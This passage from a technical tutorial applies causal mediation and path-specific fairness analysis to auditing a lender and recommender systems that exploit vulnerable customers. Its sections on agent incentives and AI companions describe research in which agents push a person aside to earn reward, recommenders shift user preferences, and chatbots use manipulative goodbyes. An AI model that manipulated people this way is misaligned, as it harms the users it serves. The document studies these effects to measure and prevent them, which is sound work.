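through debt:      E[S(F(0), D(1))] − E[S(F(0), D(0))] = 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06
```

About 88% of the effect therefore takes the forbidden route.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a procedure for larger graphs. The analyst first sets the trait to its baseline value and computes every other variable in causal order. The analyst then sets the trait to its other value and recomputes each variable in the same order, using the new values of the causes that feed it along a chosen path and the old values of all its other causes.

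Such quantities combine the sleep a customer would have in one situation with the debt the same customer would have in another. No real customer is in both situations at once, but Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate how one part of a cause can act without the other with the example of a nicotine patch, which delivers the nicotine in smoking without the smoke. They also point out that courts already reason this way. In 1996 an American appeals court described the central question in an employment case as whether the employer would have done the same if the employee's race, sex or age had been different and everything else the same.

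The figures above also treat the differences between vulnerable and other customers as effects of vulnerability. This is correct only if vulnerability shares no hidden cause with the flag, debt or the offer.

### Gaps that no causal route explains

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide an observed gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part comes from the trait's unmediated effect on the decision, the indirect part from its effect through mediators, and the spurious part from common causes of the trait and the decision. The lender's program has no vulnerability field, so its gap has no direct part.

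They illustrate the spurious part with a company that hires people only for their education. As in Weerts and colleagues' example of a program that scores vocabulary, education weakens religious belief, so hardly any believers get jobs. A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness runs the usual tests for direct and indirect effects. All of them give zero, because religion has no influence on hiring by any route. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore define separate direct, indirect and spurious effects within a chosen group, which together account for the whole gap. The direct one, for instance, is

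```
P(decision if trait = 1, mediators as if trait = 0 | group) − P(decision if trait = 0 | group)
```

Researchers disagree about whether a spurious gap counts as discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim classify it as a form of indirect discrimination and mention redlining, where lenders avoid neighbourhoods whose racial make-up differs from others'. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) argue in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* that a correlation produced by a common cause should not count.

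Leaving out the part of the gap that comes from a common cause would be a mistake in an audit of exploitation, because an auditor who reports only causal effects could clear a lender that profits from vulnerable people. Suppose that night work isolates people, which makes them vulnerable, and also keeps them online late, while vulnerability itself doesn't affect their hours. With the same percentages as before, the gap in offers would still be 0.51, but only the 0.06 through debt would be an effect of vulnerability. The lender would still select the same people and profit from them just as much. In the original example with 200 offers, the audit quantity Q would still be 28.8, because it depends on who gets the offers and how they respond, not on why they are online late.

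### Training a predictor to avoid a forbidden route

Nabi and Shpitser turn path-specific effects into a constraint on training. The developer chooses the model that fits the data best among those whose forbidden effect lies between two limits:

```
maximize the likelihood of the data
subject to  lower limit ≤ estimated forbidden effect ≤ upper limit
```

If the auditor tolerated a forbidden effect of 0.05, for example, the lender would have to cut the flag's weight from 0.6 to about 0.067, since 0.067 × 0.75 ≈ 0.05.

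One test of this method used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions but not directly. In a model without this constraint, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from white to black was to multiply the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Removing race from the model reduced it further, to 64.0%.

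Accuracy fell more in the Adult census data, where the constraint forbade the direct effect of gender on income and any effect along paths that lead first from gender to marital status. Through these forbidden paths, being male multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. The constraint brought this factor close to 1 but cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping the gender variable did not reduce accuracy, but it did not remove the forbidden effect.

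Part of the loss comes from how the method treats new people. The constrained model describes what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world", but applicants come from the actual world, where gender has already influenced their marital status and work. The method therefore replaces these details with averages from the fair world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) identifies this as a key difficulty.

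Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that such averaging discards information about the individual. They instead estimate what a person's features would have been without the forbidden influence, and base the decision on those corrected features. In a linear model, if a trait adds 3 points to a score, the program subtracts 3 points from everyone with the trait and keeps the rest of their score. For more complicated relationships, they use neural networks to estimate the corrections.

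The lender's flag is a yes-or-no variable, so its corrected value would be a probability. Of every 16 vulnerable customers with the flag, 1 would have had it even without being vulnerable (0.05/0.8), provided vulnerability never stops anyone from staying up late. The program would count the flag as 1/16 for these customers. For those with high debt, the chance of an offer would fall from 0.90 to about 0.34. The average chance across all vulnerable customers would be 0.25, which exceeds the 0.19 for other customers by exactly the allowed 0.06.

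But the lender has to know who is vulnerable to apply this correction. Kilbertus and colleagues find a similar difficulty in a linear model. If the predictor does not have access to the trait, removing the trait's unresolved influence generally removes some allowed influence too. It would be reckless to give an exploitative lender a field recording who is vulnerable in order to make it fairer. Here the lender can delete the flag instead. For features that also carry legitimate information, a correction may be worthwhile if someone other than the lender holds the vulnerability labels.

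### When debt also causes late-night activity

People may also stay up late because they are worried about money. This adds a route:

```
vulnerability --> high debt --> late-night flag --> offer
```

Suppose that all vulnerable customers with high debt have the flag, as do half of vulnerable customers without high debt. Among other customers, 12% of those with high debt and 2% of those without it have the flag. The overall flag rates are still 80% for vulnerable customers and 5% for others. With the original program, the effect through debt alone is still 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, because high debt adds the same amount to every customer's chance of an offer, whether or not they have the flag.

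Now suppose that the optimizer learns that late-night activity predicts a purchase only among people who are short of money. It changes the rule so that the flag counts only in combination with high debt:

```
0.1 + 0.2 × debt + 0.6 × flag × debt
```

The total effect is about 0.40, since 58% of vulnerable customers and 18% of others get an offer. To find the part that runs through debt alone, the auditor keeps each vulnerable customer's flag as it is and imagines that the program sees the debt this person would have had without the vulnerability. The calculation goes as follows:

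1. With their actual debt, vulnerable customers get offers at a rate of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.58. The last 0.6 is the share who have both high debt and the flag.
2. With the imagined debt, the rate is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × K, where K is the share who have the flag as they are now and would have high debt without the vulnerability.
3. K depends on how the two debts go together in the same person. Let j be the share who would have high debt either way. All of them have the flag. Another 0.3 − j would have high debt only without the vulnerability, and half of them have the flag. So K = j + 0.5 × (0.3 − j) = 0.15 + 0.5j.
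4. Nobody can observe j, because each person has only one of the two debts. The known rates of 0.6 and 0.3 imply only that j lies between 0 and 0.3.

| Share with high debt either way (j) | Effect through debt alone | Effect through the flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.330 | 0.068 | 0.398 |
| 0.18 (the two debts are unrelated) | 0.276 | 0.122 | 0.398 |
| 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.398 |

The forbidden effect could thus be anywhere from 17% to 40% of the total. Neither a larger sample nor an experiment that made people vulnerable at random would narrow this range. The experiment would only confirm the rates of 0.6 and 0.3.

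Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove more generally, in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, that experiments cannot determine the effect along chosen routes if the trait influences a variable along a chosen route and that variable influences the outcome along both a chosen route and an excluded one. They call the variable a recanting witness because the calculation needs it to have one value on one route and a different value on the other. Debt is the recanting witness here. If there is no such variable and no hidden common cause, experiments can determine the effect.

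Their proof uses two models that agree on the result of every possible experiment. In both, a variable equals 1 for two thirds of people when its cause is off and for one third when it is on. In one model, nobody would have a 0 both with the cause off and with it on, while in the other a third of people would. When they build a recanting witness from this variable, the chance of the outcome along the chosen routes is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second. They also note that linear models avoid the problem, as the lender's original rule does.

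In their medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which threatens a patient's survival and also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if doctors prescribed antibiotics as though the patient had not taken AZT. The researcher would then have to assume that the patient has pneumonia when working out survival, but does not have it when working out the prescription.

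An auditor can get around the problem by assuming that vulnerability never gets anyone out of debt, which would fix j at 0.3 and select the last row of the table. That seems reasonable for most people, but somebody who becomes depressed may also stop spending. *PC-Fairness* (2019) develops methods for calculating bounds when no such assumption is safe.

The auditor could also permit everything that follows from debt, including sleepless nights, and forbid only the direct route from vulnerability to the flag. That route's effect is 0.158, which can be calculated without knowing j. The definition of unresolved discrimination implies this division, because debt is a resolving variable. A standard that forbids every use of the flag is stricter, but the auditor can then calculate only a range for the effect. Regulators who write such standards should check whether anybody could measure compliance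 with them.

### Path-specific effects as a training objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the same mathematics to train artificial agents. Their starting cause is the agent's action, and the forbidden routes run through what they call delicate state. This is any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to specify a good reward, such as a person's political beliefs. An ordinary agent may learn to change people's beliefs if that increases its reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as though the delicate state had developed as it would under a default action:

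```
ordinary objective:       return(action, delicate state after the action)
path-specific objective:  return(action, delicate state after the default action)
```

The agent then gains nothing by changing the delicate state. Developers can simulate the default with a policy they trust, assume a natural rate of change, or hold the state at its current value.

In a small test, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long route.

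A second test used a simulated news recommender with ten types of user, whose preferences were the delicate state. The new objective slowed the drift in their preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. They also warn that experiments cannot identify these effects over more than one time step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

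The method does little to protect people who are already vulnerable. When Farquhar and colleagues made their agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. They regard this as useful flexibility. But although a recommender trained the same way would have no incentive to make users lonely, it could still exploit those who already were. The lender's offers do not change who is vulnerable, so this objective would not change which customers it chooses.

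### Who decides which routes to allow

The most common objection is that the important decision, which causal paths to forbid, comes before the mathematics. Nabi and Shpitser accept that this is a "domain specific issue". A strength test may be a fair reason to reject applicants for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even though the causal graph is the same. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to each field.

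Defenders reply that every fairness test contains such a choice and that the path-specific test makes it visible. Comparing only the overall offer rates amounts to forbidding every route, including the one through debt. *Mind the Gap* (2024) suggests a legal basis for the choice, since courts already consider which factors a business necessity can justify. Binkyte and colleagues propose that experts in the field sort mediators into explaining variables and proxies, and that a single explaining variable should make a whole route acceptable. This rule would excuse the lender's use of sleeplessness caused by debt, which seems too generous when the lender is profiting from the sleeplessness.

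Kilbertus and colleagues point out that judging every route separately would be tedious, so the choice between their sceptical and benevolent presumptions matters a great deal in practice. The sceptical one is safer for optimizers, because a program that searches thousands of features for a strong response will find proxies that no auditor thought to list, and a firm is better placed than its customers to explain why it needs a feature. But some harmless features will stay forbidden until somebody defends them.

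### Whether vulnerability can be a cause

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to speak of the effect of a social category. Nobody can assign race or gender at random, and it is unclear what would stay the same about a person who had always belonged to another group. Because of this difficulty, Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on proxies, such as the name on an application. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) follows the maxim "no causation without manipulation" and restates questions about mediation so that future randomized trials could test them. Its answers are closely related to those from nested counterfactuals, which it avoids, except where there is a recanting witness.

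The objection has less force against many kinds of vulnerability, because people move in and out of them. A doctor can treat depression, and a charity can pay off rent arrears. But vulnerability is a broad label, and removing it in different ways may have different effects. Treating a customer's depression might restore their sleep, while paying off their arrears might reduce their debt without improving their sleep. Makhlouf and colleagues note that standard causal methods assume there is only one version of the treatment, an assumption they think usually holds for traits such as gender. It fails for vulnerability, so an auditor should name a condition and a way of changing it, for instance "if this customer's depression had been treated six months ago", and accept a separate answer for each condition.

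### Relying on a graph that nobody can fully check

All these results depend on the arrows in the graph. If late nights cause depression instead of the other way round, vulnerability has no effect through the flag, and the 0.45 in the first example becomes a spurious gap even though the data are the same. As with the two lenders, more data of the same kind would not show which direction is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this can happen even if everybody agrees which variables are resolving.

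Binkyte and colleagues suggest having experts correct a graph proposed by a causal discovery algorithm, which may help but leaves the experts' assumptions untested. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, shows that hidden common causes can make a supposedly fair predictor unfair, and provides tools for calculating how sensitive a result is to them. Nabi and Shpitser criticize researchers for "redefining success" by deleting inconvenient arrows from a causal graph until an effect becomes measurable. They would rather admit failure for now and wait for a better method.

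The causal graph is easier to establish for software than for human decision makers, because an auditor can inspect the last part of it. With access to the lender's program, the auditor can change the flag and debt separately and confirm the weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The arrows between vulnerability, debt and late nights are still uncertain. For these, the auditor can use clinical research and records that show which came first, and repeat the calculation for each graph that experts consider plausible. If the forbidden effect is large in all of them, the dispute about the graph matters little. If it is large in only some, the auditor should report the disagreement instead of choosing a graph to settle the case.

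## Mediation analysis of states that a system induces

Path-specific fairness measures how vulnerability leads to an offer. A system can also make people vulnerable, for instance by frightening them or winning undeserved trust. Mediation analysis can estimate how many sales depend on such an induced state, which is the mediator between the system's action and the purchase.

Suppose the lender stops choosing recipients and sends every customer an offer. It tests two wordings by assigning them at random. The neutral message describes the loan, and the emotional one adds a countdown clock and a warning about families without savings. An auditor measures who is distressed after reading, and the lender records who borrows:

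| Message | Share distressed | Purchase rate if distressed | Purchase rate if not distressed | Overall purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Emotional | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The total effect of the emotional message is 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11, or 110 extra loans for every 1,000 customers.

### Dividing the effect of a message

Let M(1) be the distress a customer would feel after the emotional message and M(0) the distress the same customer would feel after the neutral one. Let Y(a, m) be whether the customer borrows after message a with distress m. The effects, averaged over customers, are

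```
total effect            = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
natural direct effect   = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]
```

The new quantity is Y(1, M(0)), the purchase decision of someone who reads the emotional message but feels only as much distress as they would have after the neutral one. Robins and Greenland defined such effects in 1992 and called them pure and total effects. Pearl later renamed them natural effects, according to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015).

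Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), explains the use of these effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons. A regulator might similarly want to know how many loans the lender would still sell if its message no longer caused distress but customers distressed for other reasons remained distressed.

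The mediation formula gives the answer, provided that the assumptions discussed below hold. It combines purchase rates under one message with distress rates under the other:

```
E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ P(purchase | emotional, m) × P(m | neutral)
              = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16
```

The sum runs over customers with and without distress. The direct effect is 0.16 − 0.14 = 0.02, and the indirect effect is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. For a yes-or-no mediator, the indirect effect also equals the emotional message's effect on distress (0.3) multiplied by the effect of distress on purchases among people who read that message (0.3).

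Pearl's own definition of the indirect effect divides the total differently. It keeps the neutral message and gives customers the distress that the emotional message would have caused. They would then borrow at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20, which makes the indirect effect 0.06 and leaves 0.05 for the direct effect. The two answers differ because distress increases borrowing more when it comes with the emotional message. An auditor should state which version a report uses. For the regulator above, 0.09 is the right figure because it counts the sales that would be lost without the induced distress.

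A direct effect can also depend on vulnerability. In this example, the emotional message makes no difference to people who stay calm, so the whole direct effect, 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.02, comes from the 20% who would have been distressed anyway. The lender did not cause their distress, but it sells more by sending them the emotional message.

### Why randomizing the message is not enough

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that the formula is correct under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

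- Among customers with the same background, the choice of message is unrelated to how distressed they would become and what they would buy.
- Among customers with the same background who read the same message, distress is unrelated to what they would buy at any given level of distress.

"Background" means characteristics the auditor measured before the message arrived. Each background group must also have some chance of getting either message and of ending up distressed or calm.

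Random assignment guarantees the first part but not the second, as *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out, because the lender randomizes the message and not the customer's reaction. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order version considered public order more important and were on average less tolerant of the rally, although the difference in tolerance could be due to chance. The original researchers thought that the students' greater concern for public order explained their lower tolerance. But conservative students may both care more about public order and have more sympathy for the Klan, and randomizing the news report does not remove that connection.

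Research on chatbots has the same difficulty. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, varied how a companion chatbot responded when people said goodbye. Manipulative replies, such as a hint that the chatbot had more to tell them, increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Mediation tests pointed to anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, as the reasons. The experiment is good evidence that the replies kept people talking, but weaker evidence that these emotions were why, because people who are curious by nature may feel more curiosity and also write more to any chatbot.

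For the lender, the most worrying confounder is a lasting vulnerability that raises both distress and purchases. The following figures for 1,000 customers would produce exactly the trial results above:

| Group | Customers | Distressed: neutral | Distressed: emotional | Loans: neutral | Loans: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting vulnerability | 200 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 170 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 0 | 300 | 80 | 80 |
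| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 140 | 250 |

Suppose distress does not affect borrowing within either group. After the emotional message, the 500 distressed customers still take 170 + 30 = 200 loans, a rate of 0.4, and the 500 calm ones take 50, a rate of 0.1. The mediation formula again attributes 0.09 to induced distress, but the true indirect effect is zero. All 110 extra loans go to people who were vulnerable before the trial, perhaps because they find a deadline hard to resist.

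The trial's result therefore has two possible explanations. The lender may be frightening people into borrowing (the distress explanation), or it may be frightening 300 people to no effect and profiting from 200 others (the vulnerability explanation). Both are troubling, but a less frightening message would reduce sales only under the distress explanation.

An auditor who had measured lasting vulnerability beforehand could apply the formula within each group and would correctly get zero. When nobody has measured the confounder, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (Cheng, Guo and Liu, 2022) suggests using a neural network to reconstruct it from recorded proxies, such as job type and postcode. The method works only if the records contain enough information about the confounder and the assumed causal graph is right, and the auditor cannot confirm either from the lender's trial.

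Some confounders remain a problem even when the auditor measures them. Suppose the emotional message also makes people trust the lender, and trust affects both their distress and whether they borrow. Trust is then a recanting witness, as debt was for path-specific effects, and sequential ignorability does not allow adjusting for something the message has changed. Robins showed that the effects can still be identified if the message has the same direct effect on a person at every level of distress. That condition fails here, because the direct effect is 0.1 for distressed customers and zero for calm ones.

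### An assumption that no experiment can check

The second part of sequential ignorability also requires that what customers would buy after the emotional message, at a given level of distress, be unrelated to how distressed they would have been after the neutral message. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists this as a separate assumption. Statisticians call it cross-world independence because it connects two situations that cannot both happen to the same person.

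Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how this assumption can fail even without ordinary confounding. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves older people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages natural knees, so it slows only people who have not had the operation. It also causes bad scarring, so it lowers quality of life only among people who have. Within either group, the gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life, so a researcher who checked each group would find no confounding. But the gene still connects how fast people would walk without the operation to the quality of life they would have after it, so the mediation formula miscalculates how much of the operation's effect comes through walking speed.

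A more elaborate trial would not solve the problem. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* considers an experiment that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator, which for the lender would mean four combinations of message and distress. If purchases differed from those in the simpler trial, that would show that something confounds distress and purchases, but matching results would not rule out a cross-world connection. Sending each customer both messages in turn would help only if the first had no lasting effect, which is unlikely for a message designed to frighten people. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the cross-world assumption "fundamentally metaphysical".

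The error may be small in practice. Andrews and Didelez tried 327,680 combinations of settings for their knee example. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was never wrong by more than about 0.04 in the range they considered plausible, although the relative error could be almost 70%. For the lender, an error of 0.04 would be twice the estimated direct effect.

An auditor who drops the assumption can still calculate bounds. With the formula that Andrews and Didelez give for yes-or-no variables, the lender's direct effect lies between −0.14 and 0.16, so its indirect effect lies between −0.05 and 0.25. Because the range for the indirect effect includes zero, the trial alone does not show whether induced distress raises sales. If the auditor assumes that the emotional message never calms anyone and that distress never discourages a reader from borrowing, the range for the indirect effect narrows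 to between 0 and 0.15.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, suggest a different solution that relies on a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic people have before treatment that determines what their mediator would be under one of the two treatment conditions. In a vaccine trial, for instance, the marker would identify the people who would catch the disease without the vaccine.

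The lender's auditor could look for such a marker by measuring distress just before the message arrives. Suppose the neutral message changes nobody's state and the emotional one never calms anyone. The earlier measurement then shows who would have been distressed after the neutral message, even among customers who received the emotional one. To estimate E[Y(1, M(0))], the auditor uses the actual purchase rate of the 200 customers who were already distressed. For the 800 who were calm, the auditor uses the purchase rate of those who stayed calm. The auditor has to assume that the rest of the 800 would have bought at the same rate if they had also stayed calm.

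| Explanation | Purchase rate of those already distressed | E[Y(1, M(0))] | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerability | 0.85 | 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.25 | 0 |

One extra measurement thus distinguishes two explanations that the original trial could not. The auditor can also test part of this reasoning, which would be wrong if many people became distressed after the neutral message or calmed down after the emotional one. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that good markers exist in most settings, and asking people about their distress may upset or forewarn them. But measuring the state beforehand takes little effort compared with the harm of the mistake it can prevent.

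### Questions that an experiment can answer

Another approach replaces the natural effects with quantities that do not involve incompatible situations. The most direct way to do this is to manipulate the mediator. Binkyte and colleagues note that researchers may not assign people at random to smoke, and deliberately distressing people to see whether they borrow would be unethical too. Reducing distress is easier to defend. The lender could add a reassuring call or a two-day wait for a random half of the customers who get each message. If this kept everybody calm, the distress explanation predicts a purchase rate of 0.1 after either message, so the emotional message would gain nothing, while the vulnerability explanation predicts that the full gain of 0.11 would remain.

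This experiment measures a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the message when distress is fixed at one level for everyone. Under the distress explanation, this effect is zero and the natural direct effect is 0.02. They differ because the intervention also calms people who were distressed for other reasons. This interpretation assumes that the intervention affects sales only by calming customers. A waiting period also gives them time to find a cheaper loan, so a drop in sales after a wait is weaker evidence of distress than a drop after reassurance.

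**Interventional effects** also involve changing the mediator, but with values drawn at random from a group. The analyst imagines giving each customer a random draw from the distress levels in the group that received the other message, rather than the distress that this customer would have felt after that message. The calculation needs no cross-world assumption. When nothing confounds distress and purchases in the lender's trial, it also gives 0.02 and 0.09.

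Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that such an effect can differ from zero when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose that the emotional message distresses 500 customers who never borrow. Another 500 borrow only when distressed, and the same half of them are distressed after either message. The emotional message then sells no extra loans, but 75% of all customers are distressed after it, compared with 25% after the neutral one. If distress were assigned to customers at random, the second group would take out 375 loans at the first rate and 125 at the second. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 250 loans per 1,000 customers, or 0.25, which Miles shows is the maximum in such a case.

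Drawing separately within each of the two groups would fix this example, but Miles proves that the problem can persist when the treatment changes a confounder. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop these effects, had argued that the problem arises only in extremely unusual circumstances, when there is no overlap between the people whose mediator the treatment changes and those whose outcomes depend on the mediator. Such complete separation does seem extremely unusual, but Miles also shows that ruling it out does not ensure that the effect has the right sign. An auditor can use interventional effects to estimate what would happen if distress became less common, but should not cite them as proof that a message frightened customers into buying.

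**Separable effects** are defined by dividing the treatment into components instead of manipulating the mediator. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives an example in which nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. The direct effect of smoking is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking, which a future trial could measure. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses the same reasoning to separate the effects of surgery from those of the accompanying anaesthesia.

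Messages are much easier to split into parts than operations. The lender could send a third version that keeps the countdown clock and removes the warning about families. If the warning affects sales only through distress and the rest of the message causes none, this version should produce a purchase rate of 0.16. A clearly different result would mean that the mediation formula or the division of the message was wrong. The warning may also make people read the offer more carefully, in which case the trial would measure how many sales the warning produces but not how many are due to fear. That total is often enough for a regulator deciding whether to ban the warning. The method works less well if a language model writes each message afresh, because there is no fixed component to remove.

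### How recommenders change preferences

A recommender can change people gradually over months, and a trial that exposes users to a harmful version for that long may do the damage it is meant to detect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating such changes before deployment. Earlier simulations relied on researchers' rules for how preferences develop, but Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. For each user, the model predicts the next preferences, simulates a choice from what a new recommender would show, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats.

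They then compared the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", changes that they trusted not to be especially harmful. One candidate was the way preferences would develop if users saw random recommendations. Their measure of the difference is

```
Σ [ value of chosen items under the preferences that developed
    − value of the same items under the safe preferences ]
```

where the sum runs over time. This closely resembles a natural indirect effect, because it keeps the items that people chose under the recommender and changes only the preferences. It shows how much of the engagement depends on the recommender having changed its users.

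In the simulation, a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One that optimized only for immediate engagement did so less. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, the long-term system was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than a system trained to avoid unsafe preference shifts. All the users were simulated, though, and the method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents explains why the method needs a rule of this kind. If the rule treats a compulsive click as a sign of liking, the model will record a growing compulsion as a growing preference.

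Later work includes more realistic simulations and experiments on actual platforms. *SimUSER* (2025) simulates users with language models. After 50 of these agents had scrolled through more than 20 pages of only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher. This reproduces a known effect of repeated exposure, but a language model may have learned about the effect from its training data. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a particular feed changes people.

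*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that replaced some real users' preference profiles with randomly chosen ones. This comes close to the random baseline of Carroll and colleagues and shows a weakness in that baseline. The users with random profiles also saw posts that were less popular, so a random feed is itself a treatment, and comparing these users with others does not isolate the effect of personalization.

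A lasting change in behaviour may also have a different mediator from the one the auditor suspects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with a temporary campaign to promote social good on a platform. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Changes in users' feeds and other patterns in the data suggested that the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign. The mediator was at least partly the platform's model of its users, and an auditor who looked only at clicks could have mistaken this for a change in the users themselves. To distinguish the two, an auditor could show the same feed to people who were exposed to the campaign and people who were not, and check whether they still behaved differently.

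### When the system does not change the vulnerability

Mediation analysis is the wrong method if vulnerability is a moderator that the system doesn't change. In the original loan example, an offer to all 1,000 customers produces 58 extra loans, 50 of them to vulnerable people. Since the offer makes nobody vulnerable, the natural indirect effect is zero and the natural direct effect is 0.058. An auditor who reported that none of the effect passes through vulnerability would be correct, but would miss that most of the extra loans go to vulnerable people.

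The portion eliminated does capture this dependence. It is the total effect minus the effect that would remain if the mediator had a fixed value for everyone. If nobody were vulnerable, the offer would raise purchases by only 0.01, so the portion eliminated is 0.048, or 83% of the total. Miles explains that it is not a measure of mediation because it can be large even when the treatment never changes the mediator. That is an advantage for an auditor who wants to know how much sales depend on vulnerability, whatever its origin.

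Deployment records can lead to the opposite mistake. When the lender sends offers only to the 200 flagged customers, 80% of the recipients are vulnerable, compared with 5% of everyone else, because vulnerable customers are more likely to be flagged. Someone who put these figures into the mediation formula would wrongly conclude that the offer raises the probability of being vulnerable by 0.75, and that 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18 of its apparent effect of 0.202 comes from making people vulnerable.

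The same emotion can be a moderator at one time and a mediator at another. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a 28-day randomized trial with close to 1,000 people, in which the effect of voice conversations on well-being depended partly on users' initial emotional state. That initial state is a moderator, while a user's state after two weeks of conversations could mediate the system's effect on later behaviour. An auditor should therefore calculate the audit quantity Q from distress measured before the system acts, and needs a later measurement only to find out whether the system has made more people vulnerable.

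## Noisy measures, bounds and sensitivity analysis for unobserved vulnerability

Most of the calculations so far assume an auditor can look up who is vulnerable or distressed. In practice the auditor will have a short questionnaire, an outside survey or a model's guess, all of which contain errors. The auditor can sometimes correct for these errors if their rates are known, but will usually have to report bounds if they aren't.

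### Correcting a questionnaire's mistakes

Suppose the auditor gives a screening questionnaire to all 1,000 customers of the original lender. It correctly marks 70% of vulnerable people and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Among the 200 people with offers, it marks 112 of the 160 vulnerable people and 4 of the 40 others, which is 58% of the group, while the true share of vulnerable people is 80%. Among the remaining 800, it marks 28 of the 40 vulnerable people and 76 of the 760 others, which is 13%, while the true share is 5%.

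If v is the true share of vulnerable people in a group, the share that the questionnaire marks is

```
observed rate = 0.7 × v + 0.1 × (1 − v) = 0.1 + 0.6 × v
so          v = (observed rate − 0.1) / 0.6
```

This gives (0.58 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.80 for the people with offers and (0.13 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.05 for the rest. The 0.6 is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. The mistakes multiply the gap between the groups by 0.6, shrinking it from 75 points to 45.

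An auditor will rarely know the catch rate exactly. If it could be anything from 60% to 80%, with false alarms still at 10%, the same answers imply the following:

| Catch rate | Vulnerable among people with offers | Vulnerable among the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 6% | 90 points |
| 70% | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| 80% | 69% | 4% | 64 points |

The lender selects vulnerable people heavily in every row, so the selection claim does not depend on the exact catch rate. The false alarm rate matters more for the people without offers. If it were 5% instead of 10%, about 12% of them would be vulnerable. The false alarm rate cannot be above 13%, because the formula would then give a negative share. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) cites general versions of both steps for traits with several categories. One inverts a table of error rates, and the other derives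 bounds from the table.

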